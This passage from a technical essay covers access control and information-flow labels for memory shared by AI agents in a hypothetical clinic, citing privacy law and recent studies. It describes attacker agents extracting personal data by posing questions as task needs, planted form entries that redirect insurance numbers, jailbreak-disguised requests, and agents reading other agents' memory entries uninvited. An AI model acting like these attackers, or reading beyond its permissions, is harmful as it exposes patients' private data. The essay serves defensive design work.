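The clinic should store two entries. "Unavailable Tuesdays 10 to 11" goes under preferred times, and the reason, if the clinical agent needs it, goes under symptoms or another clinical field. The clinic has to split the information before anything enters the pool, because a search could otherwise return the original sentence. The agents then also don't have to write a harmless version mid-task, which Gupta and colleagues' models did badly.

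The shortened entry must still let the scheduling agent choose a suitable time. "Busy on Tuesdays" reveals slightly less, but it would rule out nine o'clock, when Ana is free. The scheduling agent may also need to know whether the commitment is weekly and whether it can move. The intake agent can record both without giving the reason, although a fixed hour every week may suggest therapy.

### What the law requires

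Data-protection law already requires some of this work. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. It also restricts reuse for incompatible purposes and makes the organisation responsible for showing that it complies. The matrix, with a reason for each cell, would help a European clinic demonstrate compliance.

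Article 25 requires the organisation to build suitable technical and organisational measures into the system's design, taking account of cost, risk and the state of the art. By default, the organisation may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, and this limit applies to how accessible the data is as well as how much is collected. An open pool fits this requirement badly, even if its agents are told to be discreet, because every agent has access by default. The article leaves the choice of measures to the organisation, so it doesn't require a matrix or any particular memory product.

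In the United States, HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires a clinic to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the health information needed for its purpose. The standard doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives information for treatment. So the clinic can send Ana's full record to a specialist treating her, but it has to limit what it sends to her insurer.

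The exception covers only disclosures and requests, so it does not let every agent at a clinic read everything. When an agent reads the clinic's own records, that is an internal use, and HIPAA requires the clinic to identify which members of its workforce need access, to which categories of information, and under what conditions. This is close to the matrix, with staff roles in place of agents.

Neither law mentions AI agents, and meeting the legal minimum may not be enough to protect Ana. Minimisation requires each piece of data to be necessary, but several necessary pieces can together reveal something that none reveals alone.

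### Harmless flows that reveal something together

Nissenbaum retells an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Later, a guest says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks can work out that the guest is a murderer, though neither remark reveals this on its own.

Ana's billing data could work in the same way. Some procedure codes almost name the condition, such as a code for a psychotherapy session. Ana's code, for an extended consultation, is vaguer, but it is still evidence. Take an invented clinic with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have depression. Sixty of those 100 have extended consultations, and so do 90 of the other 900. Given the code, the chance that a patient has depression rises from 10 percent to

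60 / (60 + 90) = 40 percent

Now let the billing agent also read the appointment list, which shows who sees the clinic's mental health nurse. If 45 of the 60 do, and 10 of the 90, the chance for a patient with both is

45 / (45 + 10) = 82 percent

The matrix keeps the diagnosis field from the billing agent, but it cannot keep the agent from guessing.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents notice when their answers add up in this way. They gave each agent a table that was harmless alone. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might match those numbers to purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. A questioning agent that combined all three could learn that John had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but had no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he was probably worried about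 his heart.

The researchers used 119 scenarios, balanced between harmful and harmless inferences, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. Qwen3-32B always played the questioner, and three models took turns as the agents holding the tables. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of harmful inferences the agents completely blocked, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

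| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| The same, with the history of past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
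| One agent votes several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| All agents vote, with a shared history | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With reasoning alone, Qwen and Gemini refused harmless questions as often as the ones they should have blocked, so they showed no sign of telling them apart. A list of sensitive combinations hardly helped either model, even with past queries added. With both the list and past queries, GPT-5 blocked 92.1 percent of the questions it should have blocked and answered about as many harmless ones as before.

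The questioner received a correct plan for combining the answers, so the test measures something close to the worst case. An ordinary billing agent has no plan to uncover Ana's diagnosis. The models also date from 2025, and the improvement from Qwen to GPT-5 suggests that newer ones might do better without elaborate defences.

With Qwen and Gemini, the shared vote gave the best balance between answering harmless questions and blocking harmful ones, most of which it still blocked. A single vote to block stops an answer. But the agents can vote sensibly only because they pool their histories of questions and answers, and those histories contain the fragments that are dangerous in combination. A clinic that used this defence would create another shared store, which would need its own row in the inventory.

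Restricting each agent separately doesn't solve the problem either. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied pipelines in which each agent passes its output to the next. They measured leakage as mutual information, which is how much an output tells an observer about a secret. If each of N agents leaks at most ε about its own secret, their upper bound on what the final output reveals about all the secrets is

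(2ᴺ − 1) ε

For four agents, the upper bound is 15ε, though actual leakage may be far lower. The proof also assumes that the agents' secrets are independent, whereas Ana's diagnosis, procedure code and visit length are closely related. The clinic therefore can't use the formula to calculate its own risk, but it still has to assess what the whole system reveals.

For each agent, the developers should check what it could infer from the fields it may read about the fields it may not. Sometimes they can limit these inferences by making a field less specific or by assigning two jobs to separate agents. The insurer needs the exact procedure code, though, so the clinic may have to accept that the billing agent can guess some diagnoses. The clinic should then be stricter about what else that agent can read and where it can write.

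### Rules that depend on what an agent has read

A fixed matrix is awkward when an agent may use either of two sources but shouldn't combine them. The clinic's billing agent might legitimately need procedure codes to file claims and the appointment list to charge for missed visits. Blocking either source would stop one of these jobs, and allowing both would permit the 82 percent guess.

Financial firms have a similar problem with analysts who advise competing companies. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the industry's solution into a mathematical model. The model groups all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. An analyst may start with any company. After reading about Oil Company A, the analyst can still read about Bank A, which is in a different class, but can no longer read about Oil Company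 B.

Write y(o) for the dataset that contains file o, and x(o) for its conflict class. A reader may open o if, for every file o′ that the reader has already opened,

y(o′) = y(o) or x(o′) ≠ x(o)

The system has to record what each agent has read, because that determines what the agent may read next. At the clinic, Ana's procedure codes and her appointment list would be two datasets in one conflict class. Once the billing agent has read her codes to file a claim, it can't open her appointments, so a separate session has to handle the missed visit.

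A policy must control writes as well as reads, because an agent can copy information to a place where others will find it. In Brewer and Nash's example, one analyst can read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, the second can read about both oil companies. Their write rule therefore bars an analyst who can read unsanitised information in one dataset from writing to another. This rule would have stopped the billing agent from posting Ana's diagnosis on the task board.

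The write rule can also block legitimate work. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, pointed out that it lets a reader write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler proposed a version that changes the conflict classes as information moves. Under the original rule, a clinical agent that had read Ana's symptoms in one dataset would need an exception to write her visit length, a number of minutes, to another. Brewer and Nash do let sanitised information flow freely, but they assume that sanitising works and set aside the problem of inference.

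The wall can also separate patients. If Ana's and Ben's records are in the same conflict class, an agent that has read hers can't read his. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class, so a clinic with a hundred patients would need at least a hundred readers. The clinic can meet this requirement without hiring more staff by starting a new agent session for each patient.

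This works only if a new session starts empty. Brewer and Nash warn against keeping a separate history for each process, because one person could then read both competitors' files through two programs. Ana's and Ben's sessions should count as one reader if Ben's session can retrieve notes that Ana's session saves, or if both sessions report to one orchestrator.

Current systems have begun to use similar checks. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, which keeps a history for each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on the system deciding on requests one at a time. Otherwise, the billing agent could request Ana's codes and her appointments at the same moment, and the system might approve both before recording either.

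## Choosing a memory layout and enforcing it on every path

The clinic's matrix permits 14 combinations of agent and field, but it has no effect until software enforces it. The developers have to decide how to divide the memory, then apply the same rules to every way of reading it.

### Four layouts

Multi-agent frameworks tend toward one of two extremes, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Either all agents share all memory, which leaks private information, or each agent has its own store and learns nothing from the others. Developers also have other options.

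| Layout | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | A careless search can't cross from one store to another | Anything two agents both need has to travel by message or exist twice |
| One store divided by namespace | There is one service to run, and its divisions are easy to inspect | A search that covers too broad a namespace crosses the divisions |
| One store with permissions on each entry | Access can follow the matrix exactly, including its conditions | Every entry needs the right permissions, and every read has to check them |
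| Private stores plus a small shared one | Working notes stay private, and the shared part is small enough to review | Something has to decide which entries become shared |

If the clinic chooses separate stores, giving each patient a store is a good first step. With two patients, this leaves 24 of the open pool's 56 flows, including the ten that the clinic needs. Giving each agent a store instead leaves only eight flows, all between Ana's and Ben's tasks in the same agent's memory, and the clinic needs none of them. After separating the patients, the developers can restrict what each agent reads within a patient's store.

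Namespaces would work for that second step, but the clinic would need 700 of them for a hundred patients, because each patient has seven fields, each with a different combination of writer and readers. Software can easily generate these namespaces. The developers shouldn't let the agents invent the names, because two agents may choose the same one and overwrite each other's entries.

The last layout depends on how entries get into the shared part. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats deciding which candidate memories become lasting and shared as a separate problem from access control. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a strict version of this layout, in which the shared workspace holds configuration, generated code and version history, but never transcripts, reasoning or tool logs.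 Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit its contents, and viewers can load and query it without changing the base copy.

A combination looks best for the clinic. Each patient gets a store with the seven fields, the matrix sets the permissions on them, and each agent keeps its working notes elsewhere. Software, not the agent, should decide what enters the shared fields, because the agents in Gupta and colleagues' tests often put notes in the wrong store. The scheduling agent can then fetch its three fields by name instead of using a similarity search, which could return Ana's symptoms if it ranked results badly.

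### The price of separation

Separating agents' memory can also prevent them from completing their work. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) measured this with groups of four agents doing short arithmetic tasks. Two agents in each group held halves of one problem. For example, one might have to multiply the digit sum of its number by the digit sum of a number that only its partner had. Each agent could save intermediate results in a store, and no prompt mentioned that other agents existed or could read the store.

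The researchers then gave each agent a store that looked identical but could be read only by that agent. A second researcher repeated the experiment with independently written software. The table shows how often both partners answered correctly in the valid runs.

| Model | Shared store | Private store | Shared store, replication | Private store, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
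| GPT-5.4 mini | 16 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 29 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The fall from 49 to 0 came from cutting a flow that the task needs. Neither partner had the other's number, so without the shared store they could only have guessed. The clinic would see a similar loss if it hid the visit length from the scheduling agent. The experiment gives no reason to expect a loss from removing the seven flows between agents that the clinic's work never uses.

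Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded, even with a shared store, because its agents rarely saved their half. At least one partner did so in only 10 of the 50 runs with a shared store, and in 9 of 50 in the replication. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, the model succeeded in 48 and 50 of 50 runs. A shared store therefore helps only if agents write down what the others need.

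Agents also have to check the store at the right time. GPT-6 Astra's agents all checked it at the start, when it was empty. The prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting, and when the researchers removed that clause, joint success fell from 49 of 50 to 1, and from 47 to 0 in the replication. At the clinic, the software could avoid this problem by putting the visit length into the scheduling agent's context when a booking starts.

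Other results from the experiment support separation. In the main study, an agent that saw someone else's entry in a list of the store's keys went on to read another agent's entry in 493 of 501 runs. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves in all 50 runs, whether or not anyone else could read them, because they had no way to tell. If the clinical agent believes a scratch folder is its own, it may well write Ana's diagnosis there. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating stores where nobody intends to share, using namespaces where they do, and logging the author of every entry.

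### Permissions on each entry

Permissions on single entries allow finer control. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies them to a system with several users and several agents. The system records which users may call which agents, and which agents may use which resources, such as a database or a tool. Both lists can change over time. Every entry carries a permanent record of when it was created, which user it came from, which agents contributed to it and which resources they used.

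Suppose agent a is serving user u at time t. It may see entry m if

agents(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

Here A(u, t) is the set of agents user u may call at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources agent a may use at time t. An agent may read an entry only if the user may call every agent that helped make it and the reading agent may use every resource used to make it. The system applies current permissions, so an agent that loses access to a database also loses access to old entries that came from that database.

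The rule can hide more than the clinic wants. If the clinical agent reads Ana's clinical notes and sets her visit length to 40 minutes, the notes become one of the entry's resources. The scheduling agent may not use the notes, so the rule hides the visit length from it along with the diagnosis. To share the visit length, the clinic would need to declare an exception for that field.

It is too loose in another respect. Ana and Ben are both allowed to call the intake agent, and that agent uses no restricted resource when it stores Ben's remark about mornings. The remark therefore passes both tests when the scheduling agent is working for Ana. Rezazadeh and colleagues handle such cases by dividing memory into a private tier, whose entries are visible only to the user they came from, and a shared tier, whose entries can reach other users. Ben's remark is protected only if it is stored in the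 private tier.

Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the system in three settings, using GPT-4o throughout:

- Five users asked questions about news articles, with full access to six specialist agents. When half of the questions overlapped, sharing memory cut calls to the knowledge bases by up to 61 percent compared with isolated memories. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent on average.
- Four business roles had different permissions. Partial sharing still reduced the number of calls, but the questions had no reference answers, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy.
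- Five users gained and then lost permissions while they asked science questions. Accuracy rose and fell with their access, and the logs showed users reaching only the agents and resources open to them at the time.

The 61 percent figure comes from the setting with no restrictions, so it doesn't measure how much sharing helps when permissions apply. None of the three settings included anyone trying to get around the rules. A language model rewrote entries before the system stored them, for example to remove names. Rezazadeh and colleagues warn that such models can occasionally breach the policy despite the other controls.

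### Filtering before or after the search

A system can apply a permission rule before the similarity search, so that the search ranks only permitted entries, or afterwards, to remove forbidden entries from the results. Both can keep a forbidden entry out of the agent's context, but filtering afterwards can miss permitted ones.

Suppose the clinic keeps a hundred patients in one store, and the scheduling agent searches for morning preferences while booking for Ana. The search returns the 20 closest entries, and the software then removes those of other patients. If each result is equally likely to concern any patient, the chance that none of the 20 is Ana's is about

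0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent

The agent would then conclude that Ana has no preference. Including her name in the query would help, but the result would still depend on the ranking. Fetching more candidates also helps, but it slows the search and sends more forbidden text to software that might log it.

Filtering first avoids the crowding. *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several users and agents, enforces access at the index, where the search takes place. Rezazadeh and colleagues likewise select the closest entries from those that satisfy their rule. Filtering first requires the index to hold current permissions, but a condition such as "only while a booking request is open" changes too often to copy into every entry. The clinic can search only Ana's store and then check the frequently changing conditions on the few results that come back.

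### Rules in code and instructions in a prompt

A simpler approach is to give the model everything, tell it who is asking and what the policy is, and let it decide what to reveal. *GateMem* (2026) tested how well this works in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households where many people write to one memory. Its 2,218 test questions include some from people who are entitled to the answer, some from people who aren't, and some about information that a user has asked the system to delete.

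The table shows results for GPT-5.4, which always received the identity of the person asking and the relevant policy. A violation means the model revealed protected information or failed to refuse or redact when it should have.

| Method | Medical: authorised questions answered | Medical: violations | Office: authorised questions answered | Office: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
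| Plain retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Retrieval that uses identity and policy data | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |

A model given the rules still breaks them fairly often. Adding policy data to retrieval reduced violations in both settings. In the medical setting, it also removed so much evidence, or made the model so cautious, that the system answered just over a third of the legitimate questions. In one case, the system refused to show a pharmacist a medication list the pharmacist was entitled to see.

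These figures don't measure how well a strict permission check would work. The policy-aware method didn't strictly enforce permissions, since it still had violations in 10.9 percent of the medical cases. The benchmark's permissions also depend on relationships and events described in ordinary conversation, so any fixed rule would have difficulty there. The clinic's permissions are easier to check because its seven fields exist before the conversation begins and a program can look up each one in the matrix.

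Fixed rules also resist attack better. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that many defences rely on a second model to detect attacks or plan safe actions, and that attackers can mislead that model too. They instead put the policy in a monitor outside the agents, which allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. El Yagoubi and colleagues' interceptor for messages and memory writes applied the same idea to data.

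Code can't catch every leak, though. If the visit-length field accepts free text, the clinical agent can write "40 minutes because of her depression", and a check that looks only at the field's name will let it through. The clinic should make that field accept only a number.

### Testing a live memory service

Margalit and colleagues tested such controls on MemClaw, a commercial memory service, in May 2026. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, the vendor, and the paper calls the study a self-evaluation, not an independent audit. The team published the logs and reported the unfavourable results prominently.

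For the main leak test, the researchers set up four groups of six agents within one customer account. One agent in each group wrote two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, for a total of 192 searches. Twenty-eight of those searches should return the secret, and the other 164 should not.

Search returned the secret in 72 of those 164 cases, or 44 percent. It also missed 4 of the 28 secrets it should have found. Each query was the secret's own text, which a real outsider wouldn't know, so the test made the secrets unusually easy to find. But a permission check should work however good the query is, and the searches included the agent's own group as a filter.

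An agent can also fetch an entry directly if it has the entry's identifier. In MemClaw, an agent at trust level 1 may write within its own group but needs level 2 to read another group's entries. In a test, a level-1 agent requested another group's entry by identifier, and MemClaw returned it.

MemClaw identified the requesting agent from its credential and discarded any agent name that the caller supplied. But the code that fetched entries ignored this identity and checked only that the entry belonged to the same customer account. The researchers had at first suspected that the service couldn't tell which agent was asking.

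MemClaw's operators fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, all 36 cross-group reads by level-1 agents failed, and all 36 by level-2 agents succeeded, as they should. The service now returns "not found" for a forbidden request, so the agent doesn't learn that the entry exists. The evidence for the original fault is a small test and a reading of the code, because nobody can reproduce the fault on the repaired service. The fix covered reads by identifier, and the paper doesn't report a fix for search.

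### The confused deputy

Margalit and colleagues describe the fault as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The name comes from a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A computing company let customers run a compiler and choose a file for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. One customer chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

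In MemClaw, the deputy was the code that fetched entries. It had access to the whole account's memory and used that access for an agent with much narrower rights.

Agents can be deputies too. Ji and colleagues include this among the ways one agent's message can make another exceed what the user's task requires. Suppose the scheduling agent asks the billing agent for "everything you have on Ana". The billing agent is allowed to read her insurance number, so the store releases it, and the billing agent passes it on. Every check succeeds because each one tests only the billing agent's permissions.

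To prevent this, the software has to consider both parties. The billing agent may return item x to the scheduling agent only if

may_read(billing, x) and may_read(scheduling, x)

The scheduling agent's identity has to come from its authenticated session, since a sender can put any name in a message. The condition covers only what the billing agent sends back, so the billing agent can still use the insurance number to file a claim.

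A restriction can also disappear between two components that both work correctly. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system records this accurately, but the credential it issues grants permission to send mail in general, so the mail service will accept any message to anyone. The clinic would make the same mistake if it turned "may read Ana's visit length while a booking is open" into a token that gives access to Ana's whole store.

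The security principle of complete mediation requires a check on every protected operation. For the clinic, search, direct lookup, export, the summariser and the support tools should therefore all call the same permission function. If each has its own version of the rule, somebody will eventually update one and forget another.

### Other results from the live service

A second MemClaw test had a much better result. One agent wrote 40 facts for its group, and three colleagues and two agents from outside the group searched for each one. The colleagues found the fact in 117 of 120 searches, and the outsiders found it in 0 of 80.

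This is hard to reconcile with the 72 leaks in the first test, at least 52 of which crossed from one group to another. Of the 164 forbidden searches, 144 crossed groups and only 20 were within a group, where an agent could find a colleague's private secret. Searches within a group can therefore account for at most 20 of the leaks.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. Outsiders in the second test searched only once, while colleagues could keep trying for 30 seconds, but this is unlikely to explain it because the facts were already searchable by then. Poor ranking is also unlikely, because the same queries nearly always worked for colleagues. Until the cause is known, a clinic considering such a service should plan for the worse result. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory shared between users, similarly cautions that low leakage in its tests doesn't justify deploying shared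 memory without access control and a privacy review.

MemClaw correctly tracked the provenance of 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before. The researchers could trace every chain back to its start, with the right writer at each step. They had to write the entries slowly because the service accepts only ten writes per second from one customer. In earlier, faster runs, it rejected some entries and broke the chains. A busy team of agents could lose part of its history in the same way.

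The last test concerned contradictions. MemClaw can mark an old entry as outdated when a new one contradicts it, but it checks for contradictions only after saving the new entry. Before saving, a duplicate check rejects any entry that closely resembles an existing one, and contradictory statements often resemble each other. If Ana's record contains "Ana prefers mornings", the duplicate check may reject "Ana prefers evenings" and leave the old preference in place.

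In the test, the duplicate check rejected 206 of 400 writes, some of them probably because the test itself used repetitive wording. In all 90 cases where both contradictory statements were stored, MemClaw marked the older one as outdated. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before checking for duplicates, or making the duplicate check more lenient for structured facts. The clinic could avoid the problem by storing preferred times in a single field that the intake agent overwrites.

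### Links between agents

Private stores don't stop agents from sharing information with each other. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a test called MAMA, in which one agent holds a document with personal details, another tries to obtain them, and the rest cooperate on a shared task. The attacker presents its questions as necessary for the task, because the models often refused when the prompt openly told them to steal.

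Every agent had a private memory. Over up to ten rounds, each agent saw only its own notes and the messages of the agents linked to it, so all leakage went through messages. The experiments covered groups of four, five and six agents and six network shapes. The table shows the share of personal details the attacker recovered in groups of six, averaged over different positions in the network.

| Shape | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
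|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone linked to everyone) | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star with a ring around it | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star (all links go through a hub) | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

With Llama and DeepSeek, dense networks leaked more than sparse ones. The pattern was much weaker for the two OpenAI models, and with GPT-4o mini the tree leaked the most. The choice of model affected leakage more than the network's shape did. All four models are old, so the ranking of shapes is more useful than the leak rates, and even the ranking may not hold for models that leak little.

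Distance had a clearer effect. In a chain of six agents running on Llama, with the target at one end, the attacker recovered 21.8 percent of the target's details when it was next to the target, 6.4 percent when it was three steps away, and 1.3 percent when it was at the far end. Most leaks happened within the first three rounds, so a limit on conversation length would have to be very short to help. Dates, times and places leaked far more than names or official identifiers, which is a problem for a clinic, where an appointment time can itself be private.

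Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks and more distance between sensitive agents and untrusted ones. The clinic can only partly follow this advice, because its five flows already connect five of the six possible pairs of agents. Routing everything through an orchestrator would turn the network into a star, but then the orchestrator would see every message. The links in MAMA also carried free text in both directions, and the clinic needs neither free text nor two-way links. The clinical agent can send the scheduling agent a patient number and an appointment length in minutes, and the scheduling agent doesn't need a way to ask why.

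## Labelling data so that restrictions travel with it

Permissions on a store protect the entries in it, but they don't carry over to what an agent writes after reading those entries. Suppose the clinical agent reads Ana's diagnosis and then writes in the pool, "Ana will need longer visits until her mood improves." The store can still block the scheduling agent from reading the diagnosis field, but it has no way to link that field to the new note, which reveals much the same thing.

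Information-flow control closes this gap by labelling each item of data when it enters the system. The software then works out a label for whatever an agent makes from that item, and checks the new label before the result goes anywhere. The method is about fifty years old and works well in ordinary programs, but it is much harder to apply to language models.

### How labels combine

A label records who may receive an item and how far to trust it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), many systems use only two levels for each, so an item is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted.

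In 1976 Dorothy Denning described such labels as a lattice, in which some labels are stricter than others and any two have a mildest label that is at least as strict as both. A lattice can include labels that can't be ranked against each other, such as "intake and billing only" and "clinical and scheduling only".

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the rule for an agent system. Write C for the secrecy of an item or the clearance of a destination, and I for the trust an item deserves or a destination requires. Data may flow from source s to destination d if

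C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s)

The condition on C follows Bell and LaPadula's 1973 model, in which sensitive data must not reach a destination that lacks clearance for it. The condition on I follows Biba's 1977 model, in which low-trust data must not influence an action that requires high trust. Data derived from several sources is at least as secret as the most secret source and no more trusted than the least trusted one.

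Two levels of secrecy are too few for the clinic, because the billing agent needs the insurance number but not the symptoms, and the clinical agent needs the reverse. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a finer lattice whose labels are sets of permitted readers. A smaller set is a stricter label. If x comes from a and b, only those who may read both may read x:

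readers(x) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

The clinic's matrix supplies the starting labels, counting each field's writer as one of its readers:

| Field | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Contact details | intake, scheduling, billing |
| Preferred times | intake, scheduling |
| Symptoms | intake, clinical |
| Diagnosis | clinical |
| Visit length | clinical, scheduling |
| Procedure code | clinical, billing |
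| Insurance number | intake, billing |

Each field needs its own label. If the store returned Ana's record as one block with one label, that label would be the intersection of all seven sets, which is empty, so no agent could read any of it. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, therefore lets a tool label individual fields of its result.

Now the clinical agent works out how long Ana's next visit should be. It uses her symptoms and her diagnosis, so the readers of the result are

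{intake, clinical} ∩ {clinical} = {clinical}

The matrix allows the scheduling agent to read the visit length, but the computed label forbids it. The software has to follow the computed label, because otherwise the labels would protect nothing, so the scheduling agent can't get the visit length it needs to book. The procedure code has the same problem, because the clinical agent also derives it from the diagnosis and the billing agent needs it.

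Labels can separate patients as well as agents if each reader is defined as an agent acting for a particular patient. Ben's remark that "morning" means after eleven then has the readers {intake for Ben, scheduling for Ben}, so the scheduling agent can't use it when booking for Ana. An entry made from both Ana's and Ben's records has no permitted readers. The clinic's nightly summaries, which cover all its patients, would become unreadable once the clinic turned the labels on. That would be inconvenient, but the staff would learn that the summaries had been mixing patients' information.

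The trust half of the label deals with planted entries, such as the false email address for insurance numbers on the intake form. The software labels the form untrusted, and the label stays with any summary of it. If the tool that sends insurance numbers requires a trusted address, the call fails even if the summary is convincing. But Ana's symptoms come through the same form, so a visit length based on them is also untrusted, and a booking tool that required trusted input would reject it.

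### Letting a little information out

The clinic needs an exception that gives the scheduling agent the visit length without the reasons for it. A release rule can provide one by letting the clinical agent send the scheduling agent only a length of 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes. The clinical agent sends Ana's 40-minute visit as 45 minutes. A short program outside the language model checks the value and labels it {clinical, scheduling}.

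Four possible values can carry at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

of information per visit. Free text has no such limit.

The limit holds only if the agent sends one value per visit. If it may send five, the sequence can encode 4⁵ = 1,024 different messages, or 10 bits. If the agent may also choose to send nothing, silence becomes a fifth option, and a single release can carry up to about 2.3 bits. The rule should therefore also specify how often the agent may send a length and what the scheduling agent assumes if none arrives.

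A count of bits also doesn't measure how sensitive the bits are. If the clinic gave 60-minute visits only to patients with depression, anyone who saw the number 60 would know the diagnosis. The developers still have to consider what each value suggests about a patient, as they did for the procedure codes. If one length points too clearly to one condition, they can merge it with another length or give visits of that length for other reasons too.

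FIDES builds such limits into its labels. Each label can include the data's type, ranked from yes-or-no answers at the bottom, through choices from a fixed list, to free text at the top. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence, because a yes or no lets the untrusted source control only one bit.

That bit may be important. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release, where a "yes" or "no" decides whether confidential data leaves the organisation. Limiting the source to those two answers doesn't give it the authority to approve anything. They also distinguish declassification, which releases restricted data, from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. The clinic's visit length needs both. The release rule declassifies it for the scheduling agent,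 and somebody has to endorse it by deciding that a length based on what Ana typed is good enough for a booking. Endorsing it seems reasonable because a patient who exaggerates can gain at most a longer appointment, but the clinic shouldn't endorse an email address from the same form.

### Why a language model blurs the labels

In an ordinary program, the line `c = a + b` shows that c depends only on a and b. A language model reads its whole context at once, and any part of it may have affected any word of the output. Suppose the clinical agent has Ana's diagnosis and her preferred times in its context and writes, "Ana prefers mornings." The sentence may come only from the preferred times, or the diagnosis may also have influenced the agent's decision to mention them, and the text alone doesn't show which.

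*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that when a model's input mixes data from several sources, developers can currently only assume that the output carries all of the input labels. This assumption is safe, but it restricts a lot of harmless text. For example, if the input also contains clinical data, the output "Ana prefers mornings" gets the label {clinical}, and the scheduling agent can't read it, although it may read the original entry.

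In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) try to avoid needless restrictions by keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method picks out the inputs that matter and has the model answer again from those alone. If the second answer is about as good, it can carry a less restrictive label. This label doesn't rest purely on a guess about influence, because the model didn't receive the other inputs the second time. Some information from the omitted inputs could still leak, since their content may have affected which inputs were kept.

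Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with an agent and compared it with asking a model to predict the right label. Their method gave a less restrictive label in more than 85 percent of cases. In the clinic, the note about mornings could then keep the label of the preferred times. The method wouldn't help with the visit length, which depends on the diagnosis.

*GIF* (2026) measures how much one part of a model's input influences its output. It slightly changes the numbers that represent that part and checks how much the probabilities of the possible outputs change. A large change means that a lot of information flows from that part to the output. A policy could then block only flows above a threshold, but the clinic would have to choose the threshold, and a small amount of information about a diagnosis can reveal it.

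A model can also assign the labels according to what the text means. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this for dangerous requests that a team of agents has split into harmless-looking steps. A model marks risks such as access to credentials, and deterministic rules carry the marks from agent to agent and block the final step if the whole chain is forbidden. Across four benchmarks, harmful requests succeeded 12.7 percent of the time with SafeFlow, compared with 69.3 percent without a defence. The rate rose to 32.3 percent when the researchers disguised the requests with the most effective of four jailbreak methods. The rules can't act on a risk that the model failed to mark. The clinic needs such a model less, because its seven fields can carry labels from the start.

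### Keeping restricted data out of the planner's context

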